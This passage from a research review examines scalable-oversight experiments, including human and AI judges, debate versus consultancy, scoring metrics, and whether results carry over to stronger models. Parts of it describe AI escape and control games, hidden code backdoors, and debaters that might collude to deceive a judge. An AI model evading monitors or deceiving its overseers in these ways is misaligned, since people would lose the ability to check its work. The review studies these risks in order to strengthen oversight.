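Recchia and colleagues provide a good starting point by publishing the totals and wording for their questions about professional experience, constructed languages, gender, age, native language, English proficiency and education. About three quarters of the 116 participants had a university degree, so a later study that recruited a cross-section of the public would not have a comparable sample. But 35 participants gave no age, and the main statistical model excluded nine who had skipped the questions about experience or English.

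Their reporting also shows why studies should record how they paid participants. The first wave of 67 people in the main comparison earned a fixed amount per question, while the second wave of 39 could also earn 15 dollars for each of 45 questions they answered correctly. The researchers changed some instructions at the same time. Extra research advice from the AI was associated with lower accuracy in the first wave but not in the second. The second wave was smaller, so this difference may be due to chance, but merging the waves would have hidden it.

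| What to record | Why a later group needs it |
|---|---|
| Platform, country, dates and entry requirements | Secret AI use differs greatly between platforms and may change from year to year |
| Pay, bonuses and hours of work | They affect who joins and how hard people try |
| Each person's unaided score, including those the team excluded | A later group can then apply a different cut-off |
| Experience in each subject | The same person can be an expert on some of the questions |
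| How often people use AI, which systems, and for what | Practice may raise scores without any change to the protocol |
| How accurate people expected the assistant to be, and what the team told them | Prior trust affects how much evidence it takes to reject an answer |
| Tutorials and practice questions | Instruction can replace experience |
| Refusals, withdrawals and substitutes, by condition | Heavy AI users may be missing from one condition |
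| Permitted and banned tools, checks, and what happened to flagged answers | Otherwise nobody can tell how far people really worked alone |

Recchia and colleagues allowed freelancers to pass their work to someone else, and at least one did. Xu and Malkin ask authors to publish every step they take against AI use by participants, which few papers currently do in any detail. Bowman and colleagues relied on Surge AI to qualify and train their participants, so an outside group would need the company's procedures as well as the published paper.

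Even with a full record, researchers in 2026 would struggle to find people as new to chatbots as the participants of 2022. They could recruit both people who rarely use AI and people who use it every day, and report each group's scores separately. If the rare users score close to the 2022 result and the daily users do not, experience is a likely reason for the difference between the two runs.

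## Replacing human judges with weaker AI models

Some groups avoid the difficulty of finding participants by replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model, called a simulated judge. The model reads the debate, questions the consultant if the protocol allows it, and picks an answer. A team that changes its debaters, questions or rules can rerun the whole experiment within hours.

### Artificial sandwiching

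Bowman considered this shortcut, which he called artificial sandwiching, while planning sandwiching experiments with people. He estimated that an experiment with human participants usually takes several weeks to set up, whereas a new strategy for two models takes a few hours to test. In one of his examples, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones about exam questions. In another, a model that can process only a short text has to question one that has read a long document, and cannot rely on all of the answers.

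Bowman was less sure where the conflict between the two models would come from. In ordinary sandwiching, the assistant does not reliably use its ability as the person wants, but a small and a large version of the same assistant may differ only in ability. The small model's best strategy is then to hand over the task and accept the large model's answer, which involves no oversight. Researchers can create a conflict by instructing the large model to mislead, as debate does for one side, but this limits them to adversarial protocols. One reader suggested using chess, with a strong program that sometimes recommends bad moves. Bowman preferred text because he mainly wanted to try out techniques quickly before adapting them for experiments with people, which remained his priority.

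Another reader objected that the interesting part of sandwiching is getting a person's wishes across to the model, and that a debate over two given answers leaves this out. This is a fair criticism of most experiments with simulated judges, although Zhou and colleagues later came closer to testing this by giving a simulated user hidden wishes about a website.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Google DeepMind published the largest early test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, July 2024), which used models in place of people to save money and time. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the main debater and consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These models are all old now, so the results describe how models of that period judged each other.

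The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced every question to two possible answers.

| Task type | Datasets | What separates judge and debaters | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA with an explanatory article | The judge cannot see the article | Better than a judge without the article, but not better than a judge who has it |
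| Closed | MMLU, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA, GPQA, GSM8K | Ability only | Mixed, with a small advantage or none for weaker judges |
| Multimodal | MMMU, which includes images | Nothing, because only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images | Mixed |

Debate beat consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues consider this encouraging but not strong evidence, since consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline, and debate clearly beat it only when the judge could not see the article.

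They also ran versions in which the model chose its own side. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training a model on these verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. In open debate, an opponent argued against the model's choice, and the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

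The team made about five million model calls, so it could vary many details that a human study would have to fix in advance. Changing the number of turns, giving the judge worked examples, using step-by-step reasoning, and picking the best of several arguments all made little difference. The simulated judge was probably most useful in this experiment for ruling out so many variations.

Debate's weak results on closed tasks are harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. Debate may therefore have failed to help because these judges were bad at following it. Kenton and colleagues recommend training judges for the task and comparing them with people.

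### Scoring whether honesty pays

Bowman's worry about a judge who simply accepts the assistant's answer also applies to scoring protocols. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a version of the deference baseline called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be over 90 percent accurate without any oversight, and could beat a careful protocol with a weak judge.

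Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much better a model does with the judge when it argues for the truth. It requires two runs for each question. In one, the model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability p(true). In the other, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one a probability p(false). Then

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

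Suppose the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6. The ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities add up to more than one because they come from separate runs. This judge sided with the model both times, so its accuracy was 50 percent, but the model still did better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero, as it should be.

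Sudhir and colleagues use this to argue that the earlier debate experiments do not generalise to other protocols. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same exchange whichever one the researchers treat as the model under study, so ASD and judge accuracy measure much the same thing. In consultancy, the judge sees a different conversation depending on the assigned side, so accuracy depends on how often the consultant lies. Researchers usually assume it lies half the time. If the consultant chooses its side instead, the score depends on how honest current models are. Comparing debate with random consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing just the wrong one. It does not show how a third protocol that works differently from both would rank.

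The argument seems right and matters for testbeds that people want to keep using. A new model that chooses the right answer more often raises judge accuracy under OpenTrust but leaves the ASD unchanged. However, a model that concedes when arguing for the wrong answer still distorts the ASD, raising it by making p(false) very small. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such results assume current models can imitate dishonesty reasonably well.

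Their own experiment was a demonstration that used 100 mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. The published scores use a different scoring rule, which avoids infinite values and gives scores from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
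| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

These scores can be converted into probabilities for the judge alone and for simultaneous debate. On average, the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 81 percent alone and about 85 percent after a debate, a modest gain on 100 questions.

More surprisingly, consultancy did far worse than a single argument. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant makes the judge, or at least GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. But they also told the consultant that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct, while they gave the single-argument model the debaters' prompt, which asked for a plausible interpretation of the question that would make its answer right. The low score could come from the questioning, the prompt or both. It would also be rash to assume that questioning makes people easier to fool, since Irving and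 Askell added it to prevent misunderstandings.

### Where people and models start

Carro and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether models react to debate as people do. Their October 2026 paper analyses 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 by models. Each human or model judge saw two statements about a subtopic, picked one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The researchers also repeated the experiment after assigning each model judge a true or false general belief about the topic. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

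| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with assigned beliefs | After, with assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The human judges gained 16.3 points (p = .028). Among the models without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, but the decline fell just short of significance (p = .068).

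Much of this contrast comes from the different starting points. GPT-5.2 began with 15.1 percent of its answers wrong, so even a perfect debate could not have given it the 16.3 points that people gained. As a share of initial errors, its net gain was larger than theirs, at 37 percent compared with 28 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also gained more than people by this measure, though the change was not significant.

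A lack of room to improve does not by itself explain why Claude Sonnet 4's score fell. But a judge who starts with many right answers can lose many of them. Of the 92 people, 38 were right at first and four of them changed to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong changed to the right one. At these rates, a judge who started with 85.3 percent right would lose about 9.0 points and gain 5.2, ending at 81.5 percent, compared with Claude's 78.9. The difference in behaviour may therefore be small. Claude abandoned right answers about as often as people did (17 of 162) and corrected wrong ones less often (5 of 28).

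This calculation has weak points. Four people are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and someone who really knew 85 percent of the answers would probably be harder to talk out of them. The few questions Claude got wrong may also have been unusually difficult.

The human gain is uncertain as well. The 92 participants started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and lower than any other human group in the single-judge and deliberation experiments. Two other groups, who read a debate and judged it alone before discussing it with others, gained 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. That is good evidence that debate helped people on these questions, but the effect is smaller than the headline figure.

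Carro and colleagues explain the contrast similarly. They think debate helps most when it supplies facts that the judge lacks, and the models' training data probably included most of the relevant facts. The problem will get worse for anyone who reuses the statements, because a newer judge's training data is likely to cover even more of the answers.

### Assigning beliefs to a model

The researchers assigned beliefs to the judges to remove this head start. For example, they told half of the judges that humans have never developed a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges' accuracy then started near 50 percent, much as it did for people.

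With equal starting points, some models resembled people and others did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.9 points, about the same as the pooled human gain, and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed on average, but Claude and GPT-5.2 became less accurate after the debate when they held the false general belief. Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent and GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6, while that of people with the same belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent. Of the 36 people in this group who began with a wrong answer, 13 corrected it, compared with 13 of the 172 Claude judgments that began wrong.

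The starting point does not explain everything, but it is hard to say what else does. The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues note that these instructions may be contradictory for a model. The debaters also argued from the general belief behind each statement, so the debate would make it clearer which statement suited the assigned role. A model that was mainly following the instruction to answer from that role would then become less accurate, as Claude and GPT-5.2 did.

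The models also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own. Before the debate, people chose the statement that matched their general belief 67 percent of the time, while the models chose the one that matched their assigned belief 87 percent of the time. A person who wrongly thinks that supersonic airliners never existed may still pick a true statement about American aviation policy, but the models made such choices less often.

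The team tried stronger ways to make three smaller open-weight models follow assigned beliefs, including demographic descriptions and direct changes to the models' internal activity. Combining these methods made the models follow the beliefs more closely, but debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the three.

The result depended largely on the choice of model and prompt. GPT-5.2 benefited from debate only without assigned beliefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only with them. The 75,000 judgments reduce random error for each model, but they come from only eight models, and more calls to those eight would not show how another model would behave.

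### Equal scores, different judgments

An earlier comparison seemed more favourable to simulated judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied disputed claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. From 650 candidates on Prolific, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The participants completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which they could question GPT-4o for three rounds. The sessions averaged 11 minutes each and took more than 160 hours in total.

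People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Given the same task, GPT-4o without special instructions reached 69.8 percent with debate, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, reached 70.7 percent. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge. In the abstract of the published version, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues put debate's lead for human judges at 4 to 10 percent across the two subjects.

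Much of the match in these totals came from the models and the human judges getting different claims right, so the totals alone don't show that GPT-4o is a good substitute for a person. When the models judged the same claims after the same debates, they agreed with the human judge only 67.9 percent of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about 58 percent of the time. The models did better than that, and two people would not always agree either.

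Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. These personas raised its accuracy with debate to as much as 78.5 percent, but its agreement with the participants was 66.1 percent, no better than before. In consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent.

The researchers take the 78.5 percent as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI systems. A model that is more accurate than people may be a better supervisor, but it is a worse stand-in for predicting what people would do, since a team relying on it would overestimate human accuracy by about eight points. The evidence for using it as a supervisor is also limited, because GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

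GPT-4o's apparent match with people also disappears on other questions. The model finished within a point of the human judges on the COVID-19 claims, but 27 points above them on the statements used by Carro and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B also matched people on the COVID-19 claims, but it did not benefit from debate on the other statements. A group therefore cannot assume that a simulated judge that resembles people on one set of questions will resemble them on the next.

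### Which experiments still need people

The safest use of a simulated judge is to check the software, because this doesn't require the model to think like a person. The simulated judge can go through every page of the interface and reveal missing transcripts, faulty quotation checks or scores recorded for the wrong side. Finding these faults before the first paid participant arrives saves money, and the team can repeat the check whenever it changes a component.

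Simulated judges are also useful for pilots, as Bowman proposed. A pilot can show how often debaters concede, whether some questions are too easy to guess, and whether an extra round helps. The team can count the first two directly from the outputs. Whether an extra round helps depends on the judge, so a small pilot with human judges should confirm that result before the team finalizes the design.

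Using model judges to screen protocols is riskier. In the COVID-19 experiment, results from any of the model judges would have led a team to prefer debate to consultancy, as the human results did. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a team that used only Claude Sonnet 4 would have seen accuracy fall under both protocols and found no significant difference between the final scores. It might then have abandoned debate before testing it on people. A team can use several different model judges to decide what to test first, but it should not discard a protocol for human overseers because one model's accuracy did not improve under it.

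Some human reactions, such as changes in confidence, show up only in tests with people. In the same experiment, people's confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after they talked to a consultant, although their accuracy fell slightly. Claude's confidence fell after consultancy, so a test with Claude alone would not have shown the most worrying human reaction, greater certainty without better judgment. Studying fatigue, misunderstood instructions and the habit of trusting a familiar chatbot also requires human participants.

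When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of three people, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. For three copies of Claude with assigned beliefs, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 53.8 percent, which was not significant, and panels of seven did not do significantly better. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them is a poor substitute for adding people.

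If the future overseer will be a model, as in some plans for automated training, then experiments with model judges provide direct evidence and experiments with human judges are an imperfect substitute. Researchers would then need to test the model that will do the supervising.

A simulated judge also adds one more model that a developer can withdraw. An open-weight judge such as Gemma 7B avoids this, and a team can use it to check its software for years. But the judge falls further behind each time the team replaces the debaters with stronger models, and it may eventually be too weak to follow their arguments.

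## Whether conclusions carry over to stronger models

When a team replaces its model, it also has to decide whether the results from the old one still hold. Oversight experiments produce three kinds of conclusion, which carry over to new models to different degrees. Some are accuracies measured on a particular date, such as the 75.4 percent that people scored on MMLU with Anthropic's assistant in 2022. Others rank protocols, for example by showing that judges do better with debate than with consultancy. A few describe how the result changes as the model grows stronger than the judge.

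An accuracy measured in 2022 can't be used to judge how well people oversee a model released this year. Negative results also go out of date. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debates between copies of GPT-4 in 2023, but Khan and colleagues found an advantage the following year with a similar model. Whether rankings and trends last longer depends largely on what produced them.

### What people contributed in 2022

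Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts of Bowman and colleagues' experiment to see how people had outperformed the model. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none, and each extra message was associated with 7 percent lower odds of a right answer. The difference in message counts was larger in data Bowman's team shared from a rerun with a stronger model, where participants averaged 3.6 messages on questions they got right and 5.8 on questions they got wrong.

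Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. A person who does this can beat both the model and unaided people without judging whether the model's reasoning is sound.

Question difficulty could also explain this pattern. A hard question gives people more to ask about and makes a wrong answer more likely, so long conversations and mistakes would go together whatever strategy people used. The reanalysis did not adjust for the difficulty of each question. Participants also answered different questions with and without the model, so the data can't show which of the assisted questions they could have answered alone.

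On QuALITY, conversations ran to 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that the simple strategy would have been useless there, because participants had not had time to read the story and so knew few of the answers. The equal lengths fit their explanation, but they also fit the other explanation, because someone who has hardly read a story can't easily tell which questions are hard and so has little reason to spend longer on those.

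Whichever explanation is right for MMLU, participants also gained about ten points on QuALITY, where prior knowledge cannot have helped much. Looking up the model's quotations in the story let them check its answers. In the 2022 result, the gain from this checking is more likely to last than the gain from what people already knew.

### Why such a gain fades

The effect of the simple strategy is easy to calculate. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and recognise that they know them. The model gets a share a of those questions right, and a share b of the others. The deference baseline is then

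ka + (1 − k)b

Someone who answers the known questions and defers on the rest scores

k + (1 − k)b

The difference between the two is k(1 − a). The term with b cancels, so the gain does not depend on how good the model is at questions people can't answer. It comes entirely from the model's mistakes on questions people find easy, and better models make fewer of those.

The gain shrinks quickly as the model improves. For example, if people know 30 percent of the answers (k = 0.3) and the model gets 67 percent of those questions right, the strategy gains 9.9 points over the model alone. If the model gets 97 percent of them right, the gain is 0.9 points, or about one question in a hundred.

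Nobody measured k or a in 2022, but the published scores allow a rough check. Unaided participants got 57.2 percent of the four-option MMLU questions right. If they knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, they knew about 43 percent. At its best, the model got 34.4 percent of the questions wrong. If it was wrong equally often on the questions people knew, using the strategy perfectly would have gained about 15 points, compared with the actual gain of 9.8. The strategy could therefore account for the whole gain on MMLU, but this does not prove that it did.

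The formula assumes that people are right on every question they choose to answer themselves. If they are right on only a share c of those questions, the gain becomes k(c − a). With k = 0.3 and c = 0.9, the gain is 6.9 points when the model is right on 67 percent of those questions, but it becomes a loss of 2.1 points when the model is right on 97 percent. The loss occurs because people, though no less accurate than before, now make more mistakes on those questions than the model would.

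Beating the deference baseline is therefore weak evidence for a protocol if people may already know some of the answers. A team can measure how much people know by asking for their answers before showing them the model's. It can then calculate what the simple strategy would have scored and check whether the protocol did better.

### Two experiments with a model that was right 75 percent of the time

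In the two new experiments in *Confirmation bias*, participants knew few of the answers in advance, so to outperform the model they had to evaluate its output.

In the first experiment, 192 participants each discussed four questions with the model. Half of them also saw model-written arguments for both answers. Asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly, so the deference baseline was 75 percent. Participants without the arguments scored 69 percent, significantly below the baseline. Those with the arguments scored 73 percent, not significantly different from it.

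The preprint is unclear about which model set this baseline. It describes conversations with GPT-3.5, but one passage attributes both the 75 percent score and the arguments to GPT-4. If the baseline came from a stronger model than the one people talked to, the comparison would be unfair. The version published at the 2026 AAAI conference names only GPT-3.5 for this experiment. The preprint's analysis of the model's mistakes also refers to GPT-3.5's earlier answers, so the published version is probably right.

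The model's earlier answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 conversations, and participants still reached the right answer in 72 of those. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Participants therefore did some real oversight, but the overall accuracy of 71 percent implies that they also rejected roughly 100 right answers. The successes may not carry over to newer models. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

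In the second experiment, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each question before they searched the web. Half of them also received six research questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Participants scored 74 percent without the suggestions and 73 percent with them, so after hours of research both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer.

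Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. That is reasonable to some extent, since an answer from a usually reliable source becomes more likely to be right when a search turns up no objection. Participants also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Their research may have failed mainly because they seldom found the decisive fact. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39 percent of its suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

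Ten other freelancers, who had only web search, averaged 73 percent. Two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, so the comparison can't show that the AI did harm. But GPT-4 alone was about as accurate as people with web search, and combining them produced no gain.

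These results come from 2023 models under two simple protocols, and they will become outdated too. But they cast doubt on the idea that the 2022 gain was a general property of people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy when the consultant was a frontier model that chose its own answer.

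### A hundred other experiments

Research on people working with AI on tasks other than oversight shows a similar pattern. *Confirmation bias* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content.

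The result also depended on which partner was stronger. The combination usually beat both partners when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The formula k(c − a) predicts this if people's own judgments are sometimes worse than the answers they replace. The second case is a problem for sandwiching, which requires a model that outperforms the participants. A team could also see a gain turn into a loss just by updating its model.

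The meta-analysis can't show that this would happen in any one experiment, because it compares different tasks, systems and groups of people. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect. That could mean that newer systems are easier to work with, or that too few experiments were left to detect a loss.

### Whether rankings last

A better model could raise every protocol's score by a similar amount, which would preserve their ranking. But it can also reverse the ranking, even if judges treat right and wrong answers exactly as before. Suppose, using invented rates, that judges using protocol A catch half of a model's wrong answers but also reject 2 percent of its right ones. With protocol B, they catch only a quarter of the wrong answers but never reject a right one. On questions with two options, these rates give the following accuracies:

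| Model's own accuracy | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| 97 percent | 96.6 | 97.8 |

Protocol A wins by more than seven points with the weaker model but loses by about one with the stronger, where it also falls below the deference baseline. It may still be the better choice for catching rare but dangerous mistakes. Reporting how often judges catch wrong answers and how often they reject right ones is therefore more useful to later groups than reporting a single accuracy figure. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, for example, arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped when the model was wrong.

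Judges' behaviour can change too. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, but not for every judge that Carro and colleagues tested. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to find out why debate helps in some cases and not others. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, which has no critic. No model has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong, and the judge can see the whole problem.

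The experiments tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The table gives gains in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the debater solved alone (%) | Problems the judge solved alone (%) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
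| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant and the other two differences were not. The size of the capability gap does not explain the pattern. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Its gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

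Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained from debate, and neither held for the other two. In the reviewed cases where the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67 to 82 percent of the time in consultancy, but 16 to 31 percent of the time when a critic took part.

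The researchers acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, since they tested just five pairs. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could be the real cause. Still, a ranking is more useful to a later group when it is reported with its conditions, because the group can measure both conditions for its own models in a short pilot instead of assuming that a result from May 2026 still applies. All the judges were AI models, so it is unknown whether the conditions also hold for people.

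New protocols can also overturn a ranking. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models that disagree look for the reason, and each may adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges reached 62.1 percent accuracy on expert-level questions with this protocol, compared with 49.2 percent with standard debate. The researchers focused on questions where the two models start with different answers and at least one is right, so choosing between the answers at random would have been about as accurate as debate.

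That ranking depends on the models being honest. The theoretical analysis assumes that when the two models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer. If they usually agree, accuracy depends mainly on the models and hardly at all on the judge, which is close to simple deference. The researchers assume that the models reason in good faith and concede that neither protocol protects against a fundamentally dishonest one. The ranking could therefore hold for years among cooperative models and still be a poor guide to overseeing a deceptive one.

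### Measuring a trend

To see a trend, researchers have to vary the strength of the model or the judge within one experiment. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with 14 models. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, who tries to keep control, and an opponent called Houdini, who tries to escape it. They rate both with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the guard has rating G and Houdini has rating H, the guard wins with probability

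1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The guard wins half its games against a Houdini with an equal rating and about 9 percent against a Houdini rated 400 points higher.

The researchers gave each model two ratings in every game, one as guard and one as Houdini. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and used the difference in general ratings as the capability gap. They expected performance in a game to stay flat until a model was good enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when more intelligence no longer helped. Models roughly followed this pattern in a simple counting game, where the strongest ones discovered the perfect strategy.

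The four oversight games showed different trends. The last column gives the estimated percent chance that oversight succeeds when the general ratings are 400 points apart.

| Game | The overseer's task | Change as models get stronger | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of six | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7 |
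| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly changes | 9.4 |

The four figures are not directly comparable. In Debate, a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, so the estimate of 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, even though it is far higher than the other three. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

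In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Once nearly every attempt produces a working backdoor, attackers' win rate should level off unless models also learn to hide their backdoors better.

Recchia and colleagues raise a more basic objection about debate. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers. The upward trend would then reflect the judges' knowledge rather than their ability to evaluate arguments. Scoring each judge on the same questions without a debate would help separate the two. The debate results also come from only 20 questions in each of four datasets, and on one of these, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

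### What extrapolation assumes

A measured trend has an advantage over a single accuracy figure because a team can test it on the next model. The team can use the trend to predict the new model's rating in each game from its general rating, then run the games to check. A match increases confidence in the trend, while a mismatch shows where the old result stops applying.

Extrapolating beyond the tested models is riskier. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so a system 400 points above even the weakest would be rated 1503, well above the strongest model in the study. All the success rates in the table are therefore extrapolations. Engels and colleagues assumed that the straight lines continue without levelling off, although they expect performance to level off eventually and saw this happen in the counting game.

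The success rates are also based on the assumption that people can build up oversight in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. If each of five steps succeeded 90 percent of the time, the whole chain would succeed 59 percent of the time. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but a similar model at the next step may miss the same mistakes.

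Conclusions also carry over only if stronger models behave the same way. The researchers told their models to play the deceiver, and they note that advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge instead of exposing each other. A trend line fitted to models that deceive on instruction can't be used to predict when a model might start to deceive for its own reasons.

The largest gap for human oversight is that all the players were AI models. AI guards improve along with the systems they oversee, but people do not gain hundreds of rating points from one year to the next. If the guard is a person, only Houdini's line matters. That line is almost flat in the debate and Wargames results, so a human guard might do about as well against stronger models there, but would fall behind in Mafia and Backdoor Code. This is a guess, since nobody has rated people in these games.

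The trends come from experiments with AI judges, while most of the evidence about people comes from studies of a single model. Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring a trend in people when they found that human judges were more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater than with two weaker models. Bowman's team also has data from two models on the same kinds of questions. The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues compares the length of the conversations in the two runs, but the change in participants' gain over the model alone would be better evidence of whether the 2022 result was already weakening.

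Extending a trend also requires access to the older models. Engels and colleagues ran most of their games within two months in early 2025. Before they ran the debates, the service they used stopped offering Gemini Pro, one of their weakest models, so the debate game had one fewer model at the lower end of its line. They also assumed that developers had not changed the other models in the meantime. A group that wants to add this year's models to the same lines would need to rerun some of the original ones to make sure the new ratings are on the same scale.

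## Which parts other research groups have reused

A research group that wants to rerun or extend an old experiment can download its questions or copy its debate rules from the paper, but it has to install or rebuild the interface and hire its own participants. So one would expect later studies to reuse the questions and rules but not the interfaces or participants. The table tracks reuse of these parts across nine papers from 2022 to 2026. A dash marks an open point.

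| Study | Task set | Protocol rules | Interface or code | Transcripts or judgments | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Inherited (draft of QuALITY), arguments new | New form of debate | New | Released | New |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Inherited, including the arguments | Inherited, rebuttals added | Adapted | – | New |
| Bowman and colleagues | Inherited (MMLU, QuALITY) | Sandwiching, relaxed | New | Samples printed, the rest shared later | New |
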